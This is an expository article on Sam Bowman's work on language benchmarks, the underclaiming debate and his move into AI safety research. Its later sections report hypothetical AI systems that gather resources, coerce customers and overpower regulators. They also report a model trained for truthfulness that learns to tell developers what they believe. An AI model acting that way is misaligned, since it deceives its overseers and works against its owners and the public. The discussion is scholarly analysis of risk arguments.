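# Sam Bowman's move from language benchmarks to AI safety research

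## GLUE, SuperGLUE and Bowman's doubts about benchmarks

Samuel R. Bowman is a computational linguist who helped build the tests researchers used to rank language models around 2019, and who later turned to AI safety. His background is in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language. He received his doctorate from Stanford University in 2016 and went directly to the faculty of New York University (NYU). Since 2022 he has been on leave from NYU to work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where his work has included testing those models for unwanted behaviour.

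NLP researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, so that different systems' scores can be compared. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a benchmark from the task it is meant to measure. For example, reading comprehension is a task, and a particular collection of passages and questions, scored for accuracy, is one attempt to measure it. Most of Bowman's later doubts are about how well benchmarks measure the tasks behind them.

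### SNLI and MultiNLI

Bowman's first benchmark tested natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. He wanted to know how much neural networks understood of what sentences mean, and inference let him test this with text alone. Existing datasets were far too small for the networks of the time, which learned each task from scratch. In Potts's *Podcast episode* (2023), Bowman told Potts, one of his two doctoral advisers, that the best expert-written collection had about a hundred examples and a newer one had about 5,000.

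Bowman and his Stanford colleagues made the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about half a million sentence pairs. They showed crowdworkers, people hired online for small paid jobs, a sentence and asked them to write three more: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. The technical sense of "contradiction" is awkward to explain, so the researchers explained it in terms of photo captions, without showing the workers any photos. Two sentences contradict each other if they could not plausibly both be captions of the same photo.

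Scores on SNLI climbed quickly, and Bowman noticed that a system could score very well without being an impressive language tool more generally. Nearly all the sentences described everyday scenes, such as children or dogs on a beach, and a network could do fairly well by memorising which words tend to go together in such scenes. MultiNLI, which he made at NYU with Adina Williams and Nikita Nangia, therefore took its sentences from ten kinds of English, including fiction, phone calls and government reports. The training data included only five of these kinds, while the test covered all ten. Bowman hoped the unfamiliar kinds would separate systems that had learned English from systems that had learned the quirks of their training text, but systems did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds as on the others. In 2023 he still could not say why.

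### GLUE

By 2018 researchers had stopped training every network from scratch. Instead, they pretrained a model on a large amount of text, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of a particular task. If one pretrained model could serve many tasks, it made sense to test it on many. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which Bowman co-wrote, assembled nine existing English datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and another is to judge whether a line from a film review is positive. Three test whether two sentences mean the same thing, and four are forms of inference, including MultiNLI.

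A research group downloads the test questions, runs its system and uploads the answers to the GLUE website. The site scores each task, averages the nine task scores with equal weight and places the system on a public leaderboard. The correct test labels for four of the tasks had never been public, which made it hard to cheat. Some tasks had very little training data (634 examples for the smallest), which favoured models that could apply what they had learned elsewhere.

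GLUE was open to any kind of system. The organisers had nearly restricted it to one method, multitask learning from scratch, but Bowman told Potts that they changed their minds at the last minute. The restriction would have excluded the pretrained models that made GLUE famous. Bowman learned from this not to build a dataset around an assumption about which system will solve it, and it is one of the few lessons he passes on with confidence.

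In addition to its nine tasks, GLUE had a diagnostic set of 1,100 hand-made inference examples, which did not count towards the average score. Each example had a tag for the linguistic phenomenon it tested. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold, and a system that only matches words will miss the difference.

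The best system at launch averaged 70.0, and Wang and colleagues concluded that solving GLUE was beyond existing methods. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE to find out how much room for improvement remained. Crowdworkers practised on 20 examples of each task, then five of them labelled each of up to 500 test questions per task, and the majority answer was used as the human answer. People averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model on 24 May 2019. By early July another model had reached 88.4.

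GLUE had reached saturation, meaning that scores were too high for it to separate better systems from worse ones. But the human score was easy to beat, as Nangia and Bowman acknowledged. Part of the models' apparent parity with people came from learning the labellers' habits. On a task built from pairs of questions posted to Quora, people scored more than 12 points below the models. Nangia and Bowman could not work out simple instructions that matched the supplied labels, whereas the models could learn the pattern from 364,000 labelled examples. On questions where all five annotators agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT, the most influential pretrained model of the period, averaged 83.5.

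### SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE followed GLUE within about a year. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), again including Bowman, put out a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. A task had to test understanding of English text, be beyond current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, and allow automatic scoring that agreed with human judgement. It also needed public training data, a simple format and a suitable licence. Many proposals failed because of their licensing or format, or because systems already did too well on them. The organisers then tested BERT and human annotators on the remaining tasks, and discarded those that people could not do without long training and those that BERT already did well on. Six proposals survived, and the two hardest GLUE tasks brought the total to eight.

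Bowman and Dahl later wrote that the organisers had to exclude the large majority of submissions because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. If they are right, the field was struggling by 2019 to produce a language test that ordinary readers would pass but a single pretrained model would fail.

When SuperGLUE launched, the best baseline, a version of BERT with extra training on related data, averaged 71.5 against an estimated 89.8 for people. The widest gap, about 35 points, was on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a system must decide what a pronoun refers to, usually by using everyday knowledge. The organisers expected these gaps to be hard to close. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this a milestone "toward general AI". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*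 (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes this as an example of a claim that such scores should not support.

### Four criteria for a benchmark

Systems had approached the maximum score on two of Bowman's own benchmarks in quick succession, yet experts could still find simple questions that the top systems got wrong. In a 2021 paper, Bowman and George Dahl of Google Research called the evaluation of many language-understanding tasks "broken". They set out four criteria a benchmark should meet, and believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four.

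For a benchmark to be valid, a clearly higher score should mean that the system is better at the task. The questions must therefore cover the full range of language in the chosen domain and be free enough of accidental clues that a system cannot come near human scores by exploiting them. Crowdsourced data is prone to such clues because people who write hundreds of contradictions reuse the same words, and a system can learn those words instead of the inference. Bowman had helped to document this weakness in a 2018 paper on inference data.

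*Reliable labels.* Some test labels are careless mistakes, and some reflect vague guidelines. Others hide legitimate disagreement, such as over whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some regulators have said yes. An earlier study that Bowman and Dahl cite found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several inference datasets. A model can learn from the training data which answer annotators usually give and then outscore any individual who just gives their own judgment, as seems to have happened in the Quora result.

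Bowman and Dahl argued that benchmarks should discourage harmful social biases, so that of two otherwise equal systems, the less biased one ranks higher. They doubted that anyone could build a dataset free of bias, and proposed running separate bias tests alongside the main one. SuperGLUE already had such a test, for gender bias, and required every entrant to run it, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores left out the bias score.

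For adequate statistical power, the test set should be large enough to detect any difference that matters between two systems. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, as does a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl write that a few thousand questions suffice to detect the first improvement "under typical conditions", and that the second needs two orders of magnitude more. They cite *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) for both figures.

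The hundredfold ratio assumes that rival models answer the same questions, as they normally do. For this case, Card and colleagues use a paired test, in which only the questions that exactly one model gets right help distinguish the models. If *d* is the share of such questions and Δ is the difference in accuracy, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 7.85 × *d*/Δ² questions. If *d* stays the same while Δ shrinks tenfold, the number grows a hundredfold. If each model instead answered its own random sample of questions, the number needed would grow with the variance of the scores divided by the square of the difference. That gives 0.16/0.01² = 1,600 against 0.0196/0.001² = 19,600, a ratio of about twelve.

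| Assumption | Questions needed, 80% to 81% | Questions needed, 98% to 98.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random samples (size of each) | about 25,000 | about 300,000 | 12 |
| Same questions, *d* fixed at 3% | about 2,400 | about 240,000 | 100 |
| Same questions, *d* predicted from accuracy | about 9,800 | about 126,000 | 13 |

The last row uses a formula that Card and colleagues fitted to ten strong GLUE models, whose answers agree more as accuracy rises. It predicts that *d* falls from about 12.5% to 1.6%. Bowman and Dahl do not state their assumption, but a fixed *d* reproduces both of their figures. That assumption is narrow, because two models with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can differ on at most 3.9% of questions. A fixed *d* would therefore have to be at most 3.9% at 80% accuracy too, where the fitted formula predicts a share three times as large. This makes thirteen the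 better general estimate.

Their practical point still holds after the correction, because every row of the table requires more than 100,000 questions in the second case. Eight of GLUE's nine test sets have about 20,000 or fewer. Card and colleagues examined 57 claims of improvement on GLUE tasks and estimated that only 46% came from comparisons with adequate statistical power. On the film-review task, which has 1,821 test questions, the average claimed gain was 0.57 points, but the smallest reliably detectable gain over the best system was about 1.02. Bowman and Dahl estimated that collecting ten labels per question for a larger test of 500,000 questions would cost more than $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions about how fast people work.

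### The dispute over adversarially collected test sets

Other researchers responded to saturation more simply, by keeping only the questions that a current model gets wrong. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a web platform for collecting such questions. An annotator writes an example, sees the model's response at once, and tries again until the model errs. Other people then check that the example is sound. The organisers train a stronger model on the results and begin another round. The team Bowman was now arguing with included Potts, his former adviser, and Williams, his main collaborator on MultiNLI.

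Kiela and colleagues point out that fixed benchmarks had begun to saturate within a year or two, while the winning systems still failed on simple examples. They argue that for a system the public will use in a critical setting, worst-case performance matters much more than average performance. They also report that models scoring above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI could not exceed 50% in the second and third rounds of an inference dataset collected this way over three rounds.

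Bowman and Dahl agreed with the complaint about existing benchmarks but rejected the proposed remedy of building tests from questions that a current model gets wrong. Suppose that models A and B each fail 10 of the same 100 questions, but not the same 10. If the test-builder keeps only the questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, even though they were equally accurate on the original test. A researcher could exploit this by building a model that makes different errors from A without being more accurate, for example by pretraining it on text that A never saw.

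Real models share many of their errors, so the effect is usually milder than in this example. Card and colleagues' formula predicts that two models with 90% accuracy differ on about 6 questions in 100. B would then answer about 3 of A's 10 failures correctly, so A would score 0% on the filtered test and B roughly 30%, which is still a large gap for equally accurate models. Filtering also removes the questions that test what A already does well, so a later model could lose those skills without scoring lower.

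Another 2021 paper, Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that NLP researchers were understating their systems' abilities and discussed absolute scores rather than rankings. Any model that makes errors will score zero on a test made up of those errors, and closely related models will also do badly. One could build a similar test on which a careful human annotator scores 0%, since many disagreements over labels are matters of judgement.

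This somewhat weakens the Dynabench team's result, because part of the drop from 90% to below 50% follows from the way the annotators chose the questions. Other people had checked the examples, so the models' mistakes were mostly real, but the score doesn't measure how often such mistakes would occur in ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues partly addressed the objection by putting two models with different designs into the next round, which ties the questions less closely to a single model's weaknesses.

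By 2023 the disagreement had narrowed. Bowman told Potts that getting to know a model by trying to break it was "extremely valuable", for the insight it gives and as a measurement. He liked a measure that Dynabench already recorded, the number of attempts a person needs before the model makes a confirmed mistake. He still objected to turning the successful attacks into a fixed test set and ranking other models on it. In 2021 he and Dahl had already allowed for occasional adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems and compare how hard each is to fool.

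### Human baselines and general understanding

Both sides in that dispute largely accepted the human scores on the leaderboards. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had obtained those scores. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a small part of the test used to score the models. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they had answered 100 questions, or 3%. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Some labels were plainly wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the recorded answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true".

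A small random sample makes the human score imprecise, though it does not by itself favour the machines. With 100 questions and a score of 89%, the margin of error is about six points either way. The best BoolQ score among the five leading systems that Tedeschi and colleagues list, 92.4%, falls within that margin. Low pay and wrong labels are more serious problems because both lower the human score, and a model trained on similarly flawed labels may learn to reproduce the flaws.

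Raji and colleagues argue that no finite set of tasks can stand for language understanding as such, so better baselines and cleaner labels would not answer their objection. They compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world but contains an arbitrary jumble. GLUE and SuperGLUE's creators chose datasets that were available and that their colleagues found interesting, rather than deriving tasks from a theory of what understanding consists of. The tasks are all in English, and they mix knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. A high average shows that a model can do these tasks and transfer skills between them, but on this view it shows nothing about understanding in general.

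GLUE's own diagnostic set gives some support to Bowman's doubts about benchmarks. In the summer of 2019, the best model's average across the nine GLUE tasks had already passed the human figure. But on the diagnostic examples, which test the same kind of inference in more detail, models reached only 0.42, while people had scored 0.80. On this scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Bowman, who commented on a draft of Raji and colleagues' paper, shared part of their view. He and Dahl conceded that nobody can prove in general that a benchmark measures the task behind it, and they limited their aim to a well-defined task in one variety of language and one subject area. But they thought a fixed benchmark could become a guide to progress again if it had more and better data, labelled more carefully. Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to use benchmarks only for specific, practical tasks, and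 to study broader abilities through methods such as audits, error analysis and systematically designed suites of test cases, rather than by adding more tasks to general benchmarks.

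## The 2021 paper on underclaiming and the replies to it

In October 2021 Bowman moved from criticising benchmarks to criticising how his colleagues wrote about the failures of language systems. *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* argued that NLP researchers, wary of hype, often described their best systems as weaker than they were, which Bowman called underclaiming. He published the final version in May 2022 under its better-known title, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*.

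Much of the paper is about citation habits, but when Bowman shared a draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI risk, he described it as an attempt to introduce NLP researchers to that subject. From conversations at conferences, he thought a large majority of these researchers either had not heard the arguments about AI risk or did not know they were relevant to language models. His public turn towards AI safety therefore began before his leave at Anthropic.

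### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman's main example was a 2017 result by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a passage. Jia and Liang added a sentence to each passage that resembled an answer but did not answer the question, and systems at the time often answered wrongly as a result. SQuAD is scored with F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of a system's answer overlap with those of the correct one. Between 2017 and 2019, F1 rose from 39 to 69 on one of Jia and Liang's two sets of altered passages and from 50 to 77 on the other. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it held for current systems.

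The newer scores do not show that the weakness had disappeared. An author writing in 2020 could fairly have said that distracting sentences still caused errors in good systems, but would have needed a newer measurement to say how often.

New research also relied mostly on old models. Bowman looked at ten 2021 papers that analysed language models and found that the median age of the models studied was nearly three years. The sample was small, but three years was a long time in this field. On a Winograd pronoun test, BERT, released in 2018, scored below chance, while DeBERTa reached 96%. Bowman told Potts that some early papers, including the one that introduced BERT, had left the Winograd task out of their GLUE results as impossible. Better-trained versions of much the same systems began to solve it soon afterwards.

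An old model is useful to study because it takes little compute to run and is easy to compare with earlier work, but an author can go wrong by concluding from it that language models in general cannot do something. Bowman pointed out that old failures mislead more than old successes do. Developers try to preserve successes and fix failures in the next generation of models, so a success from 2018 probably still held in 2021, while a failure might not.

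He also counted low scores on adversarially collected test sets, the subject of his dispute with the Dynabench team, as a source of underclaiming. Morris and colleagues in 2020, and Hauser and colleagues in 2021, had already pointed out overly strong negative claims in research on whether models can handle synonym substitutions.

### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

Another of Bowman's examples began with a philosophical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Form here is the text itself, and meaning is the link between the text and what the speaker intends to communicate. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) examines this definition of meaning in detail.

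In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages. An octopus intercepts the messages and learns which replies tend to follow which, though it has never seen the things they describe. Then it starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus does not understand its own replies, however sensible they look, and that a model trained only on text is in the same position. They add that the octopus might give itself away if A wrote about something unforeseen, because it knows nothing outside the messages. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares the illustration to John Searle's "Chinese Room".

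This argument combines a claim that is true by definition with a prediction about behaviour. If meaning is a link to something outside the text, a system trained only on text cannot learn it, whatever it scores on a test. Experiments can test the prediction that such a system will fail in unfamiliar situations.

Bowman complained that later papers turned this qualified argument into a general finding about the limits of current systems. The definition cannot support such a finding because it does not predict which questions a system will get wrong. The argument also covers only systems trained on form alone, and by 2021 some models were learning from images as well as text.

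Other researchers reject Bender and Koller's argument itself. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) denies that meaning depends on reference, the connection between words and objects. It argues that a concept's meaning depends on how it relates to other concepts, so one would have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether they have meaning. Bowman's criticism holds whichever side is right, because a paper that cites Bender and Koller on what a system can do also needs a test result.

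### From understatement to catastrophic risk

Bowman argued that underclaiming makes researchers less credible to the people who deploy language systems. An engineer who has watched a system do something researchers call impossible has a reason to ignore their next warning, even if it is correct. Bowman gave biased content moderation and résumé screening as examples of the harms at stake.

In the first version of the abstract, Bowman wrote that underclaiming limits the ability to mitigate "short-term harms", but did not explain how. A reader on the forum replied that this did not obviously follow, and that "short-term" made the harms sound unimportant. Bowman then rewrote the sentence to name credibility as the link.

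He worried more about future systems. He cited expert forecasts that highly capable AI could arrive within a few decades, and argued that preparing for it would take technical, social and political work. He added that people outside the field would be hard to persuade of the need for this work if the researchers closest to the technology denied that it was progressing. Research on AI risk was growing, and one foundation alone had spent more than $200 million on it. This research was increasingly about language models, but the people doing it had little contact with NLP.

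Bowman argued that the risk arguments mattered to NLP researchers even if they were wrong. If the concerns were sound, he wrote, the field should put work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control and evaluation ahead of building larger models. If they were mistaken, correcting them could redirect a lot of money and reduce the chance that public or regulatory pressure would stifle useful technology.

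He sorted the arguments for catastrophic risk into four groups:

- The companies or governments that first build highly capable AI could become almost entirely unaccountable. Their systems would earn large profits and replace much skilled labour, so their leaders would depend less on anyone else's consent.
- A well-intentioned developer could still give a system the wrong objective, because human preferences are complex and a measure that works in familiar situations can break down in new ones. A system could also learn a slightly wrong version of the right objective.
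- A capable system with a harmless goal would have reason to gather money, computing power or influence, since these help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Bowman noted that it could apply even to a system that only answers questions.
- Dangers may be hard to see in advance, because nobody can directly read how a neural network works. Useful systems will also tempt people to deploy them early, so safe systems would have to be nearly as cheap and easy to build as unsafe ones.

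Bowman wrote that none of these arguments was conclusive, but as far as he knew all had "resisted straightforward attempts at falsification". In 2021 this was weaker support than it sounds, because the arguments were mostly about systems that did not exist yet. His own claim that understatement leaves society unprepared also lacked direct evidence. When a forum reader asked about an empirical basis, he called the lack of one a missed opportunity. He suspected that other applied fields had experienced something similar, but he knew of no good analogy.

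### The three-part rule

As a remedy, Bowman wanted researchers to hold negative claims to the standard that peer reviewers already applied to positive ones. He also proposed a rule of thumb for anyone reporting that a model has failed a test. The report should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether that model is significantly less capable than the best available;
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

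Bowman took the idea for his rule from the Bender Rule, which asks NLP researchers to name the language they are studying. That rule is named after Emily Bender, whose argument about meaning he thought others had stretched. Under Bowman's rule, a 2020 paper could still cite the SQuAD result, but it would have to add that the systems were three years old and that Jia and Liang had written the extra sentences to mislead them.

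The rule does not help an author find out what newer models can do, so Bowman also asked for software that would make it easy to rerun an old analysis on a new model. He wanted better forecasts too. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size and training data. So far these had mostly predicted how well a model would fit its training objective, which does not directly show what it can do.

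### Replies about motives

The commenter who made the most substantial criticism on the Alignment Forum accepted Bowman's examples but rejected his explanation. The commenter observed that academics understate what existing technology can do in many fields, including ones with no hype to resist. In the commenter's view, authors copy citations without checking them. They also want the best existing method to look bad so that their own looks better, and they want their work to solve a problem that still matters. For example, Zhang and colleagues had cited the 2017 SQuAD result in 2020 as evidence of a problem that their own method was meant to solve. Denying that NLP systems can do something and then presenting one that does it would be a strange way to fight hype.

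Another reader offered Delphi, a system that makes moral judgements, as a further example. Its developers had reported that it scored 91% on their test, while GPT-3, a much larger general model, scored 52%, about chance. Their abstract did not mention that GPT-3 scored about 84% with a better prompt and a few examples.

Bowman largely agreed. He had discussed these motives in an earlier draft, but changed the framing because the authors he was criticising would be more likely to keep reading if he assumed good intentions. He added that researchers have less incentive to belittle rival methods in papers that analyse models or build datasets, which by then might have been most of NLP. Still, he conceded that his framing was a little too charitable and implied implausible things about some authors' motives.

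The abstract changed accordingly. In October 2021 it presented underclaiming as an effort to avoid reinforcing hype. The published version describes it as "often in response to" hype, which leaves room for other causes, though it still calls the practice well-meaning. The cause matters because authors who are too modest may only need a reminder, while those who gain from a weak comparison need reviewers to check it. The three-part rule is some use in both cases because it makes the model's age clear.

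### Replies from the researchers he discussed

Bender does not appear to have published a reply. Bowman thanked Tal Linzen, who studies the linguistic abilities of neural networks, for feedback on a draft. He also thanked Deborah Raji, who had led the paper criticising general benchmarks, for conversations about the ideas. It is not clear from these acknowledgements whether either of them agreed with him.

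Raji did co-write a paper with the opposite emphasis, though it doesn't cite or respond to Bowman. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that critics of AI too readily assume that it works. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI product's failure had reportedly caused harm. In Michigan, for instance, a system for detecting benefit fraud falsely accused more than 20,000 people. They argued that a system has to work before it can work too well, and so called the fear of losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature".

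Much of this is compatible with Bowman's paper. A fraud detector can be useless while researchers underestimate the best language models, and he wanted both facts reported accurately. The main disagreement is over timing. Raji and colleagues thought that worrying about very capable systems drew attention away from people already harmed by faulty products, while Bowman thought that preparations had to begin before such systems arrived.

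Some later writers have used Bowman's term less critically than he did. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which discusses using language models in public deliberation, treats underclaiming as a reasonable counterweight to exaggeration. But it finds this caution of limited value because underclaiming overlooks steady improvement and focuses on adversarial examples at the expense of typical use, which is close to Bowman's own reasoning.

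### Potts on hype

In their 2023 interview, Potts argued for some understatement. He often receives emails from people with alarming plans for AI systems. In an example he made up, someone wants to judge job applications with a model that Potts and his colleagues had trained on film reviews. Potts felt an urge to say "no way" because a flat refusal might prevent real harm, even though some other system could probably do part of the job.

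Bowman replied that he had written for other researchers, not to advise anyone on how to talk to the public. He agreed that exaggeration outside the field was common and led to bad ideas such as hasty résumé screening. But within NLP he had heard people say outright that overstating a system's abilities was a serious offence while understating them was excusable or even desirable. He also thought Potts's correspondent could honestly be told no, since rigorous evidence would show many ways a résumé screener could go wrong.

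This answer only partly separates the two audiences. Bowman's argument about credibility assumes that engineers and officials hear what researchers say to one another. If they do, a more positive account of what models can do will also reach Potts's correspondents. Bowman's better defence is that accurate evidence was enough to reject the plan. Potts agreed that accuracy was the aim. He said he winced at papers that cite 2017 work to show that models cannot handle negation, and also at casual claims that models have "solved" part-of-speech tagging.

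### Whether models can handle negation

Potts and Bowman had disagreed on Twitter in autumn 2022 about whether language models could reason about negation from a prompt, without further training. Bowman, who said they could, was thinking of prompts that gave the model a short story to continue, while Potts was asking it to reason as a semanticist would.

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman, Potts and colleagues, 2023) measured both abilities. Its exam-style test relies on the fact that negation can reverse an inference. A cowboy who fell off a horse did not necessarily fall off a racehorse, but a cowboy who did not fall off a horse cannot have fallen off a racehorse. A "not" elsewhere in the sentence may make no difference, and two negations can cancel out. In January 2023 the researchers gave six versions of each example to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The table compares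 its results under the most successful prompt with those of an imaginary system that ignores negation.

| Negation in the sentences | InstructGPT | Ignoring negation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| One, irrelevant to the inference | 97% | 100% |
| Two, both irrelevant | 98% | 100% |
| Two that cancel out | 89% | 100% |
| One that reverses the inference | 69% | 0% |
| One that reverses it and one irrelevant | 43% | 0% |

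InstructGPT's overall score of 82% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would give 50% and ignoring negation about 67%. The model did badly in just the two cases where negation changes the answer, as Potts had said.

For the other test, She and colleagues wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories. In one set, Glen is a fan of learning maths, is not a fan, or "isn't just a fan", and then finds out that he has to take calculus. A sensible continuation depends on which version it follows. InstructGPT continued 92% of the stories coherently with no examples and 95% with four, as Bowman would have expected. The researchers judged the continuations themselves and scored only those they agreed on, which excluded only 8 of 444.

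Potts concluded that nobody should trust such a model to read a legal contract, even if it handled stories well. Bowman accepted that the models did very badly on stress tests, and thought researchers should work out how much of a real task lies within a model's "comfort zone".

Further training also changed the results. After training on three existing inference datasets, DeBERTa got only 5% right in each of the two cases where InstructGPT struggled. When the researchers added training examples of the same kinds as the test, it scored 100% in all six cases. A claim in early 2023 that language models could or could not handle negation was therefore uninformative unless it specified the model, its training and the form of the question.

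## The 2022 turn to AI safety and what NLP researchers thought of the risk

In May 2022, the month the final version of his underclaiming paper came out, Bowman advertised for researchers to help him set up an AI safety group at NYU. The group would mainly use large language models to run experiments on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. He warned applicants that he would have less time to supervise them in the coming year because he would also be a visitor at Anthropic.

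### Anthropic and the NYU group

Bowman did not ask for much experience. For positions open to people who had not yet started a doctorate, a few thoughtful forum posts could be enough, and he offered to match industry pay for the right person. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, paid for the first project. The project drew on a proposal called debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges which is right.

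Bowman's research leave began in the summer of 2022, according to his NYU web page, and Potts introduced him in February 2023 as being on sabbatical at Anthropic, although some reference sites say he joined in 2024. When Potts introduced him, Bowman was still making plans for the end of his sabbatical. It became an extended leave, which his page gives as "2022 through at least 2025", and he spent most of it leading a research group at Anthropic. He continued to advise research at NYU but stopped accepting new students.

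Bowman announced the NYU Alignment Research Group in an essay on its website, where he also urged other NLP researchers to take up the subject. The essay very probably dates from autumn 2022. He was already at Anthropic when he wrote it, the group existed by the time he spoke to Potts, and he mentioned the "upcoming" round of PhD applications, which American universities mostly receive around December.

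About a dozen researchers joined at the start, though Bowman noted that not all of them would endorse everything he had written. He explained that university labs are mostly labels for clusters of people, and that he meant this label as a public commitment. He told Potts that he wanted to study questions that would "stand the test of time" rather than limitations of current models that would predictably disappear. In 2021 he had complained that his colleagues kept citing such limitations after newer models had overcome them.

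### The argument of the essay

Bowman began by noting that systems had already reached human scores on most of the benchmarks that NLP researchers found credible in 2018 or 2019, sooner than he or professional forecasters had expected. Some of this progress was accidental. By his account, nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn a task from a few examples or to reason in written steps, but it turned out to be good at both. His case for rapid progress is the best-supported part of the essay, even though the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE were easier to beat than they looked. Bowman acknowledged that many of the benchmarks had weaknesses but argued that some did not.

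He then forecast that another decade or so of progress at the same rate could plausibly produce human-like behaviour on most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. He left out robotics and whether such systems would resemble people in any deeper sense. One reason he gave was that research on scaling suggested larger models would gain abilities valuable enough to repay their cost, even if nobody knew beforehand what those abilities would be. Another was that the computation used in some experiments was already within a couple of orders of magnitude of what a human brain performs in a lifetime. The second reason is weak, since estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously and a neural network may use its computation less efficiently than a brain does.

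Several of the dangers he described depend only on how people use capable systems. He repeated his 2021 warning about the concentration of wealth and power. He also wrote that a government could use them to assign every citizen the equivalent of a censor or an intelligence officer, which might make a totalitarian state very stable.

The most speculative step is about systems that act against their owners' wishes. Bowman relied again on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal can better achieve it if it has more resources and nobody can turn it off. In his toy example, a system whose goal really was to maximise a product's profits would have reason to coerce customers and overpower regulators.

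He also explained how ordinary training might fail to prevent this. Suppose developers train a model to be truthful by rewarding answers they judge to be true. A model with little idea of its situation will probably learn to try to tell the truth. A model that understands who its developers are could learn to say whatever they believe. The two models would get the same rewards and differ only where the developers were mistaken, which is where they are least able to notice.

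Bowman wrote that models at the time did not understand their situation well enough to behave like this. He found that only partly reassuring, because it also meant researchers could not yet study the problem in the usual way, by observing it and trying fixes. This step was therefore conjecture about incentives in 2022.

Bowman named only two firm requirements for the danger: systems that are competent enough, and reasoning that people cannot reliably audit. Large neural networks already met the second. But the argument also depends on systems pursuing goals over long periods, which a competent and opaque system does not necessarily do. Bowman answered that people would build systems that did, because they would be useful. A model would only need to write plans, carry out the steps and revise the plans as it went.

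Bowman saw two possible responses to the risk. One was to stop all research worldwide that could lead to powerful AI. This would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance, and would give up much of AI's benefit. The other, which he preferred, was to make sure everyone who built powerful AI did so responsibly. That would require reliable alignment methods, their use by every capable developer, and some way to govern the people who controlled the systems. He chose to work on alignment methods because many of the open problems looked like NLP research.

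This leaves out the option of slowing down. Bowman thought that even significant regulation in the United States or the European Union would delay global progress by at most a couple of years. But by his own count, only a couple of hundred people worked on AI safety, with about 0.1% of the money going into speeding AI up, so two more years could help the field a lot.

### Effective altruism

Bowman expected readers to ask whether he was really talking about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people prioritise AI risk. His answer was "a little, but not really". Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had inspired him to donate to causes unrelated to AI. People he met through EA then introduced him to some of the ideas about AI, but he did not think those ideas belonged especially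 to the movement.

He had described a closer connection a few months earlier, in April 2022, when he called himself "an EA AI prof" in a comment on *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, was also funding part of his group's work. He disclosed that funding in the essay and encouraged others to apply for it.

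### How his forecasts turned out

Bowman's most precise forecast is in the same LessWrong comment. The post's author, alarmed by a week of new papers, had estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. A reader objected that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, had hardly moved. Bowman replied that the forecast in question already gave a more than 10% chance before spring 2025. He called this "extraordinarily aggressive" by conventional standards, and probably a little more aggressive than he would be.

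The forecast was about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. Metaculus had an easier and a harder version of the question. Bowman was almost certainly discussing the easier one, on the first "weakly general" AI, because another reader told him that the forecast dates for a stricter version were about a decade later. The easier question is about when someone will announce a single system that passes a fixed set of tests. Metaculus still listed it as open in mid-2026, with a median forecast of September 2027.

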